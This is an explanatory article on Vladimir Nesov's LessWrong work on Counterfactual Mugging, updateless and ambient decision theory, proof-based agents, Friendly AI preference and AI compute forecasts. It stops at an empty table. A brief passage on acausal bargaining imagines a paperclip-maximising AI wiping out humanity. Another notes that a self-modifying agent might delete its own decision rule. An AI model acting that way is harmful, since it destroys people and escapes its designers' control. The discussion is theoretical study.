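# Vladimir Nesov's work on decision theory, AI compute forecasts and AI risk

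## Nesov and the "Counterfactual Mugging" problem of 2009

Vladimir Nesov writes about decision theory and artificial intelligence on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, and has posted and commented there since it opened in 2009. Before that, Nesov commented on Overcoming Bias, the blog LessWrong grew out of, and wrote there that puzzling over AI, and over how a machine's symbols could mean anything, had prompted serious thought about rationality. Most of the decision theory work dates from LessWrong's first years. Since about 2024 Nesov has become better known for estimates of the computing power, data and hardware behind large AI models. The earlier work starts with a short post of 19 March 2009 about a bet that looks excellent until you learn that you have lost it.

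### Newcomb's problem and two theories of choice

The post builds on Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) credits Robert Nozick's 1969 essay with bringing it to philosophers. LessWrong's readers knew it from *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist whose essays gave the forum its start. In his version, a superintelligence called Omega sets down two boxes and flies away. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds $1,000,000 if and only if Omega predicted that you would take box B alone. You may take box B or both boxes. Omega has predicted correctly in all 100 games so far.

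An agent who follows causal decision theory considers what each act would cause. Box B is already full or empty, and nothing you do now can change that. If q is the chance that it is full, taking only box B is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so the causal agent takes both. An agent who follows evidential decision theory considers which act would be the best news. If Omega is right 99% of the time, learning that you took only box B would lead you to expect $990,000, and learning that you took both would lead you to expect $11,000, so the evidential agent takes only box B. Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people are about evenly split between the two choices.

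Yudkowsky favored taking one box because the people who do so leave rich. He held that a rational agent should win, and that any principle of choice that makes it lose should be rejected, however respectable. Nesov's post challenges this idea.

### The bet and the coin

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin and that it came up tails, so it is asking you for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have agreed to pay the $100 on tails. Omega is perfectly honest and can work out what you would do in a situation that never arises. Nothing else in the world depends on your answer. The problem is whether to hand over the $100.

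From before the toss, the deal is a very good one. Someone who would refuse neither pays nor receives anything, so refusing is worth $0. For someone who would pay, the expected gain is

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950.

After the toss, paying looks like a bad deal. You know that the coin landed tails, so the weights of 0.5 and 0.5 have become 1 and 0, and the same calculation gives −$100. The stakes and your wishes are unchanged. Only the probabilities differ, because you have updated, meaning that you have revised them in light of what you saw. Paying now neither causes anything good nor is evidence of anything good, so causal and evidential agents both refuse, as LessWrong's wiki page *Counterfactual Mugging* notes. Reaching the answer "pay" requires what people on the forum came to call updatelessness, which means choosing the policy that looks best before an observation and keeping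 to it afterwards.

Nesov ruled out several easy reasons to pay. Omega explains the game only after the coin toss, so you could not have signed a contract beforehand to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if you refused. Such a contract would have made paying cheaper than refusing, even on tails. A postscript adds two more conditions. The coin is deterministic, so even under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, it lands the same way in nearly every branch of the world, and you cannot tell yourself that a real twin elsewhere is collecting the $10,000. The deal is also unique, and you will never meet Omega again. This matters because, as one commenter calculated, paying after the fact would be worthwhile on ordinary grounds if the chance of another such game were above about 2% ($100 divided by $4,950).

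Some readers objected that a coin bound to land tails is not a fair coin. The reply was that fairness here describes what you know about the coin, not the coin itself. For example, a distant digit of pi is fixed, but until you compute it you have no reason to think it is odd rather than even.

When asked about the problem's point, Nesov said he had wanted to build a case where "the correct decision looks like losing". In Newcomb's problem, a person who takes one box gets a million dollars. In Counterfactual Mugging, a person who pays loses $100 in the only world there is, while a person who refuses loses nothing. The principle that "rational agents win" no longer settles what to do, because the two sides disagree about whether to measure winning before or after the coin toss.

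### The first replies

The post drew 299 comments. Four months later, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) still called it "the biggest hornet's nest" the forum had seen.

A commenter called MBlume made the most popular argument for paying. Imagine that Omega appears and apologises, saying it would have given you $10,000 but had worked out that you would have refused to pay $100 had the coin landed the other way. You would certainly wish you had been the sort of person who pays. Before the toss, this meeting is as likely as the one where Omega asks for $100, so you should want to be that sort of person, and wanting this commits you to paying if Omega asks. MBlume turned this into a rule that you should do whatever your past self would have committed you to, given perfect knowledge and your present preferences. MBlume then noticed a flaw, which is that a past self with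 perfect knowledge would know the coin lands tails and would have committed you to refusing. The rule supports paying only if the past self knows everything about the game except how the coin lands, and it gives no reason to limit the past self's knowledge in this way.

The appeal to regret has a second weakness. If Omega instead asked for $10,000 on tails and offered $100 on heads, you would still wish on heads that you had been a payer, although the bet would be worth −$4,950 in advance and nobody should take it. Regret alone therefore doesn't justify paying, and the argument depends entirely on the expected value before the toss.

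Yudkowsky argued that an AI that can rewrite its own code and expects to face situations like this one will modify itself to pay, because it expects to gain money from the change. He saw little value in studying a decision theory that such an AI would abandon as soon as it thought the matter over. This argument seems right for future muggings, but it does not obviously apply to the person in Nesov's story, who learns of the game after the coin has landed and has nothing left to gain by self-modification.

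Most of the refusers took this position. One would have agreed to pay while the odds were even, but saw no reason to agree once the result was known. Another pointed out that the only motive for resolving to pay is the hope of $10,000, which is gone by the time you have to pay. Defenders answered that Omega's prediction depends on how you make decisions, not on what you promise. If you would refuse after tails, that was already true of you before the toss, and it would have cost you the $10,000 on heads. The refusers did not dispute this, but they thought it no longer mattered.

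Several people argued that paying could bring a real gain. To predict you, Omega may have to run a perfect copy of you, which would also be told that the coin landed tails. You can't tell whether you are the copy, so paying $100 might earn the original $10,000. If so, even a selfish causal agent might pay. But a reply in the thread pointed out that Omega might only check which decision theory you hold, without simulating anyone, in which case you couldn't be a copy.

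The most inventive objection came from a commenter called Caspian, who imagined No-mega. No-mega is as honest and as accurate as Omega, asks for nothing, and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose that you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega, with its coin, otherwise. With Nesov's stakes, a policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is the better policy when

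4,950 × (1 − p) > 10,000 × p, that is, when p < 4,950 / 14,950 = 99/299, or about 33%.

A commenter in the thread calculated this as 9/29, about 31%. The calculation used a gain of 10 and a loss of 1, but the original stakes are 100 to 1.

Defenders of paying replied that Omega is standing in front of you and No-mega is not, and that you could just as easily imagine a third being who rewards payers and cancels No-mega out. This is reasonable, but it relies on updating on Omega's arrival, and someone who does that while refusing to update on the coin should explain the difference. One answer was that an updateless agent may still act differently in different circumstances, and that "Omega asks me for $100" was always more probable than "Omega asks me for $100 and No-mega is watching". That is probably true, but the verdict then depends on a prior (the probabilities an agent starts from, before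 any evidence) over what kinds of predictor exist, and nobody in the thread had a principled way to set one.

Before Nesov, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran reported a bet of this kind in 2007, which he attributed to Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. In it, you meet either a beggar or a god each day on the roads of ancient Greece. You may give the beggar a penny. The god gives you a gold coin if and only if you would have given a penny had you met a beggar instead. Von Korff held that you should plan all your future decisions to do best by your present expectations and then stick to the plan, which means giving the penny. Nesov's version has the same structure but is harsher, because it lacks the daily meetings that make generous people visibly richer in von Korff's.

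### An open problem for timeless decision theory

In July 2009 Yudkowsky included the bet in a public list, *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, with stakes of $1,000 against $1,000,000. He first credited it to the philosopher Gary Drescher, then corrected himself, explaining that Nesov had invented it independently and that Drescher's book has a related puzzle with a transparent box. Timeless decision theory was Yudkowsky's attempt to improve on the causal and evidential theories, and he later set it out at length in *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010). Under this theory, an agent should treat its choice as settling the output of a computation, and other copies or predictions of that computation will match it. An agent that reasons this way takes one box in Newcomb's problem. It also pays in Parfit's Hitchhiker, in which a driver who reads faces perfectly will rescue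 you from the desert only if you will really pay $100 on reaching town.

Timeless decision theory could not handle Nesov's bet, because a timeless agent still updates on the coin before it decides. The theory lacked a formal way to derive a decision made in one state of knowledge from the decision the agent would have made in another. Yudkowsky was sure that the answer had to be yes, but admitted, "I don't have a general theory which replies 'Yes'." Within a month Wei Dai, a computer engineer and regular on the forum, posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the origin of updateless decision theory (UDT), in which the agent uses its prior to choose a whole policy. Dai's first worked example was Counterfactual Mugging. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky acknowledged that Nesov and Dai "may have solved" one of the open problems.

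### A digit of pi in place of the coin

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (September 2009), Nesov replaced the coin toss with a digit of pi. Omega tells you that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8, and that because the digit is even it is asking you for $100. Had the digit been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided that you would have paid on an even digit. Your uncertainty before Omega spoke was logical uncertainty, which concerns facts already settled by mathematics. Unlike the result of a coin toss, the digit could not have been different.

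The post grew out of a reply to an argument for updating in such cases. In that argument, a policy of computing the digit and paying only if it is odd seems to win either way. If the digit is odd, Omega simulates you, the simulated you computes an odd digit and pays, and Omega rewards you. If it is even, you keep your $100.

Nesov answers that Omega is calculating what the program would do if the digit were even. The 10,001st digit is 5, so a program that gives $100 if that digit is odd will give $100 when Omega simply runs it. To find out what it would do if the digit were even, Omega has to replace the part of the code that computes whether the digit is odd with "false". The altered program gives nothing, so the clever policy earns nothing. On this view, the digit behaves just like the coin, where you also imagine replacing one piece of information in your head with another, so the argument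 for paying still applies.

A commenter then asked how far the surgery can go. Would you pay if the bet were on whether 0 is even, and what would it be like for 1 to be even? The commenter argued that there is no objective answer to what you would do in that case, so whatever Omega computes will depend on how Omega was built. An agent that knew how Omega was built could rewrite itself to suit, and no decision theory would be stable against every possible Omega. Nesov replied that the difference was one of degree. What you know about the 10,000th digit sits in one place in your mind and is easy to replace, whereas the oddness of 1 is connected to nearly everything you know about numbers. Dai suggested instead that when your calculation returns "even", you can't be certain whether the digit is even or you are the altered program inside Omega's prediction, so you should act as if you did not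 know.

Nesov was less sure about whether to pay in practice than the first post suggests. In the comments, Nesov said that an AI acting on human preferences should pay, but had changed position more than once on whether a human should. Nesov first favored paying because updateless reasoning recommended it, then opposed it because a human brain probably stops caring about the lost branch once it learns of the loss, and then became unsure again, while trusting the theory as the better standard.

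The case for paying is also harder to make with a digit of pi because, unlike a coin, a mathematical fact has no definite point "before the toss" from which to judge the policy, only states of greater and lesser ignorance. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) points out an awkward consequence. If an AI can bet on digits of pi at all, consistency seems to require that it keep its original odds forever, and go on paying even when the answer has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), from a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started from a more moderate intuition that an agent too weak to compute the logical coin should pay, and one clever enough to find the answer obvious should not. Most people would agree with that, but it is hard to say where to draw the line between the two kinds of agent.

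### Later arguments

In *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Abram Demski, who worked on these questions at the same institute, distinguished all-upside from mixed-upside problems. In all-upside problems, ignoring what you have learned benefits you in the situation you are in. The wiki page puts Newcomb's problem and Parfit's Hitchhiker in this class. Counterfactual Mugging is mixed-upside because the gain goes to another possible self, one you no longer believe in, and how large it looks depends entirely on your prior. Demski suspected that the two types might need separate mechanisms, with firm guarantees for the first and some compromise for the second.

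Demski's example was a bet on whether a large number is prime. You want to be ignorant enough of the answer to accept the bet, but not so ignorant that you fail to understand it. The question is how many quick primality tests you may use before choosing. A commenter tried to make this more precise with a small model in which the agent searches only short proofs, the predictor can use medium-length ones, and settling the coin takes a long one. The agent finds a short proof that paying yields −$100 on one outcome and $10,000 on the other, a total of $9,900. It finds nothing better for refusing, so it pays. But its reason for paying is poor. It cannot prove that the coin is hard to settle, so it cannot rule out that a medium-length proof would settle it and lead the predictor to reward everyone, including those who refuse. The agent therefore never learns what refusing would bring.

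Scott Garrabrant, another researcher in the field, preferred a version with cards, partly because Omega's speech sounds like a trick. You draw a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and you may show it to an opponent who predicts your habits perfectly but cannot otherwise see the card. The opponent then states the probability p that the card is high, and you lose p² dollars. If you draw a low card and show it, p is 0 and you lose nothing. But if you always show low cards, the opponent knows that a hidden card is high, and you lose a dollar whenever you draw one. That policy costs 50 cents a game on average, while never showing a card keeps p at one half and costs 25 cents. You should therefore hide a low card and accept a loss you could have avoided, because being a player who hides low cards reduces your loss when you draw a high one. This example is more convincing than the original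 because any poker player knows why one hides a hand.

The bet also appears outside the forum. A programmer's blog post, *"Counterfactual mugging" a.k.a. "charity"* (2018), quotes a popular retelling in which God asks for $5 and might have given $1,000,000. The retelling acknowledges that most people who hear it feel no urge to pay.

In December 2019 Chris Leong, a LessWrong writer, asked why anyone should pay the $100. Leong granted that you would have lost $10,000 had the coin landed the other way, but considered this irrelevant because it didn't. Leong also argued that you can't justify paying by saying you would have committed to it in advance, since you did not. In Newcomb's problem, acting as though you had been committed all along gets you the million, but here it loses you $100. The main reply was that anyone comparing decision theories is in the same position as someone before the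 toss, when a theory that recommends paying has the higher expected value. On this view, an agent might refuse a few muggings before it learned better, but it should not go on refusing. Leong accepted this for future muggings and said the only hard case was the one you already face.

Leong and a commenter called Cousin_it then each came up with a symmetrical bet, the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and pays $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other side. Someone who always pays ends up with $9,900 on either heads or tails, while someone who ignores the other side ends up with nothing. This is the closest there is to a conclusive argument that the other branch can matter, but it has a gap. An agent that knows it will act the same way on heads and tails can see that if it pays now, it will be rewarded now, so it has a reason to pay without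 caring about a self that doesn't exist. One proposed repair is to ask for $200 on one side and $100 on the other, so that being willing to pay one sum no longer guarantees being willing to pay the other. Even with this repair, the new bet always rewards the payer in the end, whereas Nesov's never rewards someone who pays after tails.

More recent work has asked how long a policy should bind an agent. In Demski (2024), *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Omega repeatedly makes the same request about a single coin flip. An agent that never updates on the coin has as much reason to pay the tenth time as the first, though it might well have doubts by then. *Open-minded updatelessness* deals with agents that become aware of possibilities they had never conceived of, and so must form a new prior rather than just revise the old one. It distinguishes two reasons for being updateless: the policy was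 the best one beforehand, and it makes the agent harder to exploit. It proves that when awareness grows in this way, no agent can in general have both benefits. The person in Nesov's post is in much the same position, having never heard of the game until after the coin had landed.

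## Updateless decision theory, ambient control and preference

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which recommends paying in Counterfactual Mugging, treats a decision as a fact about a program. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks you to imagine that you are the decision algorithm of an AI. You have your source code, S, and a string, X, containing all your memories and sensory data, and you must choose an output string, Y. You choose by considering what would follow if S, given X, returned Y rather than another string.

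Any program that calls S with input X will receive Y, and you can work out what it does next. Your choice also determines what a program does if it calls a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S, even though that program contains no copy of your code. Dai treats the physical universe as another program that contains S.

You may not know which program the universe is, so Dai gives S a list of programs it cares about, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function U that scores the ways they could all run. Write E for one such combined history. For each output Y, the agent forms a probability distribution P_Y over the histories, and it returns the Y with the highest value of

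Σ P_Y(E) × U(E).

The procedure never updates on X, but it still reproduces ordinary learning when learning is useful. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent gives a probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual color. The rule with the best average score over all possible orders starts at 5/10, then moves to 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. These are the usual Bayesian answers, but the agent gets them by comparing whole rules in advance.

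Dai left two large gaps. The distribution P_Y comes from a "mathematical intuition" subroutine, a placeholder for a missing theory of logical uncertainty. Nobody knew how to translate human wishes about the physical world into a utility function over programs.

Dai wrote the formal theory, but Nesov had supplied the bet. Nesov had also argued earlier in 2009, in an exchange with Dai about probability, that an agent should make one global decision by choosing a whole strategy and then following whichever part fits the situation. In Dai's August version, the agent still chose an output for one input at a time. Dai corrected this in February 2010 so that the agent chooses a whole strategy.

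### An agent that searches for proofs

Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who posts as cousin_it, replaced the intuition with proof. In Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), the world is a program that calls the agent and returns a payoff, and the agent can read the source code of both. Newcomb's problem becomes:

```
def world():
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
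    if agent() == 1:
        return box_b
    return box_a + box_b
```

Here 1 means taking only box B, and 2 means taking both. The agent goes through all proofs up to a fixed length, looking for theorems of the form "if agent() = a, then world() = u". When the search ends, it returns the action with the largest u. It can find two such theorems without examining its own code:

agent() = 1 ⇒ world() = 1,000,000

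agent() = 2 ⇒ world() = 1,000

So it returns 1, and the program pays $1,000,000.

The agent is deterministic and does not return 2, so "agent() = 2" is false, and a false premise implies anything, including that taking both boxes pays a billion dollars. Slepnev's explanation is that the agent cannot exploit this because it cannot prove that "agent() = 2" is false. If it could, it could also prove that action 2 leads to any payoff, however large, and it would return 2. It would then have disproved a true statement, which is impossible if arithmetic is consistent. The agent can therefore consider an action it will not take without discovering that the action is impossible. Slepnev offered this as a workable meaning of "could" for a machine with no freedom in the ordinary sense.

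### Controlling a program that takes no input

Slepnev wrote that the construction built on Nesov's idea of ambient control, which built on Dai's theory. Nesov explained the idea a few weeks later in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010).

A control problem usually has an input you can set and a formula for how the outcome depends on it, but the program world() has no input. Treating the calls to agent() as the input doesn't solve this, because you could replace each call with the agent's code, and then no single part of the program would stand out as the thing the agent sets.

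In Nesov's next example, the predictor runs another program, agent2(), which always computes the same answer as agent() but has code that looks nothing like it. An agent that thinks it controls only the place where its own code appears will treat the contents of box B as fixed, take both boxes to gain an extra $1,000, and leave with only $1,000. Nesov then rewrites the same problem as world3(action), with the agent's action as an explicit parameter and the prediction still inside the program. This notation makes the mistake easier to make. Nesov calls the mistake explicit dependence bias. The remedy is to substitute the agent's program for the parameter, ignore where the substitution was made, and work out every dependence from scratch.

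A commenter asked why the agent should not simply try each action in place of the call and see which gives the best outcome. That works for Slepnev's version of the problem, and Slepnev admitted that his algorithm added little there. It fails for agent2(), where the prediction contains no call to replace. I think the second example is therefore the better argument for the approach, since real predictors rarely run a copy of the person they predict.

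Nesov argues that an agent can control its output even though its code already determines that output. The agent usually cannot work out the output beforehand, but it can make statements about its own decision true as it chooses. Nesov calls the pair of theorems above a moral argument, meaning a statement whose proof justifies an action. One of the two implications is vacuous because its premise is false, and the agent's action makes the other describe what really happens. Nesov chose the word "ambient" because the agent exerts control "not from any given location, but potentially from anywhere".

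LessWrong Wiki's *Ambient decision theory* describes the result as a variant of UDT that uses first-order logic in place of Dai's mathematical intuition. The two theories are closer than their separate names suggest. Nesov at first thought UDT covered only cases like Dai's toy examples, in which programs explicitly call S, but later conceded that Dai's intuition module already included the search for hidden points of control.

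### Spurious proofs and the diagonal method

Slepnev's argument guarantees the truth of only the theorem about the action the agent takes. Suppose the search first finds "agent() = 1 ⇒ world() = 0" and "agent() = 2 ⇒ world() = 1,000". The agent then takes both boxes and loses $999,000, even though its reasoning was correct. The first statement is true because its premise is false.

Benja Fallenstein, another contributor to the discussions, first raised this problem, and Nesov was one of two people who asked for a formal example. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) supplied one. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. Let X be the statement "action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields at most 5". A helper program looks for a proof of X and hands it to the agent, which acts on any valid proof that some action is best. If X has a proof, the agent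 takes action 1, which makes X true, since the claim about other actions is vacuously true when the agent takes none of them. The formal system can prove that if X is provable, then X is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, it can therefore prove X itself. So the helper finds its proof, and the agent gets 5 when it could have had 10. The same thing can happen by accident when a long computation in the better branch lengthens the natural proof but not the spurious one.

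Nesov had already found a remedy in April 2011, in the form of a rule: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." It became known as the chicken rule, or playing chicken with the universe. Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), which credits the basic idea to both of them, gives the agent an imaginary device that reports whether any given statement has a proof. The agent then follows three steps:

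1. If the system proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff that provably follows from it.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Suppose the system proved that taking one box yields $42. Since it also proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000, it would prove that the agent does not take one box. By step 1 the agent would then take one box, so the system would have proved a falsehood. A sound system proves no falsehoods, so the only payoffs it can prove are the natural ones, and the agent takes one box.

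In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012), Nesov treated the rule as one use of the older diagonal method. The method shows that no program can predict for every program whether it halts, because some program could run the predictor on itself and do the opposite of what it predicts. An agent can use the method against anyone whose reasoning it can simulate, including itself.

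The method also works without the imaginary device, if you know the length L of the natural proofs. Suppose the agent will find them within N steps of its search. Before acting, it runs the search for a larger number of steps, M, and acts to contradict any conclusion it reaches about its own action. If it found a spurious "agent() = 1 ⇒ world() = 0" within the first N steps, that statement and the natural theorem would together refute "agent() = 1" in a proof only slightly longer than 2L. With M large enough to cover that proof, the agent would find the refutation and take action 1, which again is impossible in a sound system. The commenter endoself objected that N is part of the agent's code, so raising it might lengthen the proofs about the agent and increase L. Nesov agreed that this could happen and that the method needs a bound on L that still holds when N is raised.

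Nesov also tried the method on Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which a powerful agent faces a weak predictor. The agent can simulate the predictor, so it sees the contents of box B as settled and takes both boxes. Even the weak predictor can foresee this, so it leaves box B empty, and the agent's extra computing power costs it a million dollars.

In Nesov's proposed repair, the predictor looks for a proof that the agent takes one box, and assumes otherwise if it finds none. The agent takes both boxes if it proves within M steps that the predictor expects one. This keeps the agent from learning the prediction too early, and may leave it simple enough for the weak predictor to understand. Dai objected that the agent could still learn the prediction by simulating the predictor. Nesov answered that the agent would decide before getting that far. Dai also asked how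 the agent would know which parts of the world are opponents it should avoid predicting. Nesov replied that the post did not offer a complete decision algorithm, and suggested that controlling an event might mean being unable to predict it outright but able to predict it given each of your own actions. Nesov listed proving that both players reach the good outcome as an open problem.

### What later work kept

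In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) proved that, for a simple class of agents that know the order in which they search for proofs, only a strategy equivalent to following the chicken rule guarantees the best available action. Benson-Tilsen disliked this conclusion because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, it might delete the rule if it could rewrite itself, and the rule does not carry over neatly to agents that reason with probabilities.

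The chicken rule also misses some bad counterfactuals. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, action 1 yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not, while action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove that action 1 yields 10. That would prove arithmetic's consistency from within arithmetic, which Gödel showed is impossible if arithmetic is consistent, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Arithmetic even proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0, because only an inconsistent arithmetic would lead it to take action 1. Intuitively, though, it would have gotten 10. The chicken rule doesn't prevent this because it looks for proofs that the agent will avoid an action, and no such proof exists here.

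Proof search had more success in games between programs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that can read each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists and they cooperate. Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft. Earlier programs cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, but FairBots cooperate even when they are written in different programming languages, much as Nesov's agent could control a predictor that shared none of its code. FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, although it would gain more by defecting. The paper therefore adds PrudentBot, which cooperates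 only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector.

These programs still use proofs and Löb's theorem, but they follow a fixed rule for one game instead of ranking their own actions by proven payoffs. The general theory made less progress. In the discussion of the 2011 model, the participants had a good account of "fair" problems, where easy proofs exist, but "no foothold at all" on games where the players' payoffs differ. *Embedded Agency* (2019) still treated how to formalize "choosing" for an agent that is part of the world it acts on as an open question. Work on programs that read each other's code has continued, and the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) discusses it.

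### Preference without a physical world

In October 2010 Nesov extended ambient control beyond programs. In this version, the agent has definitions of its actual action, A, and the actual utility, U, and its work is to prove statements of the form "if A = a, then U = u". Nesov called the definition of U the agent's preference.

The agent has to work from a description of U that leaves its value open. If it already knew that U = 1,000, and then proved that some action leads to 500, it could derive a contradiction from taking that action, and could then prove that the action leads to any payoff at all. Since any set of axioms can serve as a description, U need not come from a program that resembles a world. The axioms could define an infinite set, or any other mathematical structure, and the agent could still try to make that structure as good as possible.

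In comments from this period, Nesov concluded that you can care about, and control, structures that have nothing to do with the physical world, which is itself one more mathematical structure. One critic granted that it is arbitrary to care about what actually exists and not, say, about improving Tolkien's Middle-earth. Nesov replied that you do care about Middle-earth to some tiny extent, even though it does not exist. The critic then objected that whether you have an odd or even number of eyes open is a function of you, yet nobody would say you control it in the way you control a lamp. For Nesov, the concept of "control" in decision theory is only used to lay out the consequences of each choice so that they can be evaluated according to preference, and if preference extends to abstractions, control must as well.

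The critic's better argument was that evolution shaped the human idea of a decision in a single, obvious reality, so there is no reason to expect it to extend in just one way to all of mathematics. Slightly different extensions could recommend wildly different actions. Nesov answered that evolution was unlikely to have confined our concerns to exactly the real world, and that an AI has to work with the preferences we ended up with, not the ones evolution "meant" us to have. This is a fair reason not to assume that human preference stops at physics, but it does not show that the extension is unique. Nesov admitted that the infinities involved were "scary", and had hoped to avoid them by limiting preference to programs.

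### What a Friendly AI should optimize

Friendly AI was the forum's name for a powerful AI that reliably does what is good for humanity. If preference is a full definition of what decisions should optimize, stated wishes, pleasant feelings and approval are at best evidence about it. In the comments on his October 2010 post *Recommended Reading for Friendly AI Research*, Nesov called defining the AI's goal the field's main mystery and put efficient implementation after it.

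A commenter proposed predicting how people would feel about each possible situation and choosing the best. Nesov replied that whatever maximized such a score would be a stimulus that hijacks the measure, not something anyone would want. He said that even with a million simulated people and unlimited experiments on them, you would not know how to begin, because you would not know how to interpret the data. Another suggestion was to build something like an altruistic person and let it solve the problem, since it would only need to be more trustworthy than a human. Nesov worried that humans may not keep their goals over time, and that a mind that rewrites itself countless times without fully understanding the changes could lose the original aim. His immediate, narrower subgoal was to say what an arbitrary agent's preference is, given its program.

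The reading list follows from this. It starts with Yudkowsky's essays, Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* and a draft of *Timeless Decision Theory*, then gives thirteen forum posts, from Counterfactual Mugging to Nesov's own on ambient control. The rest is ten mathematics textbooks, from an elementary introduction to category theory through topology, algebra and logic to set theory. The list has no textbook on AI, and a reader complained that nothing on it had helped with vision, language or any other practical problem. Nesov thought one of the introductory logic texts might be enough to follow ambient decision theory, but he was studying further in the hope of getting better at mathematics generally. He wrote that "reading textbooks is something I know how to do", unlike making progress on Friendly AI. In November 2011 he added a note saying he no longer endorsed the scope and emphasis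 of the mathematics list, or some of the books.

### Bargains without contact

Nesov's 2009 exchange with Dai also contained a more speculative idea, that agents in different possible worlds can trade. Suppose a fair coin determines whether agent A or agent B comes to exist, and each could produce either 1 unit of what it values or 3 units of what the other values. Before the flip, each can expect 0.5 units of what it values if both are selfish, and 1.5 if each works for the other. Anyone who pays in Counterfactual Mugging has a similar reason to accept this deal, provided each agent can tell whether the other would keep it.

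One commenter objected that A can produce nothing of value to B in a world without B. Nesov replied that people care what happens after their own deaths. He extended the idea to an AI that wanted only paperclips. It might wipe out humanity, notice that people could have built a Friendly AI instead, and restore humanity as its side of a bargain with that unbuilt AI. Commenters asked why human values should get a noticeable share among all the preferences that might have existed. Nesov proposed weighting each preference by the chance that someone would have launched an AI with it. That chance depends on how far back you look, because from early enough, humanity itself was unlikely. Nesov could say only that a shared recent history would make some bargains clearer than others.

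A later reply in the same discussion, to a question addressed to Nesov, rejected "Nesov_2009's treatment of preference as magical substance inherent in parts of things". It also replaced the word "cooperation" for these cases with the statement that agents pursue their own goals and probably interact in some morally relevant way.

In later comments, Nesov discussed commitment races, a problem that such reasoning can cause. Each side hurries to bind itself before learning what the other will do, because whoever commits first leaves the other to adapt. A weak agent might protect itself by refusing to look at what a stronger one does, which is a crude form of updatelessness. Nesov suggested, less drastically, that the weak agent can reason about the strong one without watching it, since even a very powerful agent does not control all the reasoning that others do about it. He also suggested that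 the weak agent can use what it observes for some conclusions but not others.

In more recent LessWrong quick takes (short posts), Nesov has said that decision theory should study known computations, and that shared considerations matter more than copies of the agent. Two agents with very different code may still weigh the same argument, and that can be enough for each to anticipate the other.

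## Forecasts of AI compute, data and model size, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 Nesov has mostly written about how large AI models can get, and when. The companies that train the leading models publish little about them, so Nesov works from chip counts, power supplies, prices and news about building sites.

The basic quantity is training compute, counted in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s measures a chip's speed. Most of the estimates concern pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The compute for a run is

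number of chips × speed per chip × utilization × training time.

Nesov usually assumes that training lasts three to three and a half months and that utilization, the share of a chip's top speed achieved in a real run, is 40%. An Nvidia H100 chip has a top speed of 1e15 FLOP/s (1 followed by 15 zeros), so 100,000 of them running for three and a half months at 40% utilization give about 3.7e26 FLOPs, which Nesov rounds down to 3e26. An H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a wrong guess about the number format doubles or halves the estimate.

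### Checking the chip count

The chip count is often the least reliable input, but it can be checked against power and cost. In early 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would hold 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "semiconductors" by that summer and 64,000 by the end of 2026. Nesov at first thought this was so few that OpenAI would have to train elsewhere. But Crusoe, the company building the site, described eight buildings with a total of 1.2 gigawatts. A GB200 chip needs 2.0 to 2.3 kilowatts, including cooling and other overhead, so 64,000 chips would use less than 150 megawatts. Nesov concluded that someone had counted the chips in groups of eight, which would make the total 512,000 chips, needing 1.0 to 1.2 gigawatts.

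Nesov first assumed a price of $4 million per rack of 72 chips, which put the cost of 400,000 to 500,000 chips at $22 billion to $28 billion. This estimate left out Crusoe's share of the work (the buildings, power and cooling), which was worth another $15 billion. Nesov then raised the total to between $40 billion and $45 billion.

### "Slowdown After 2028"

Nesov's best-known forecast, *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), applies this method to four generations of training system.

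| Year | Chips | Total speed (FLOP/s) | Training run (FLOPs) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
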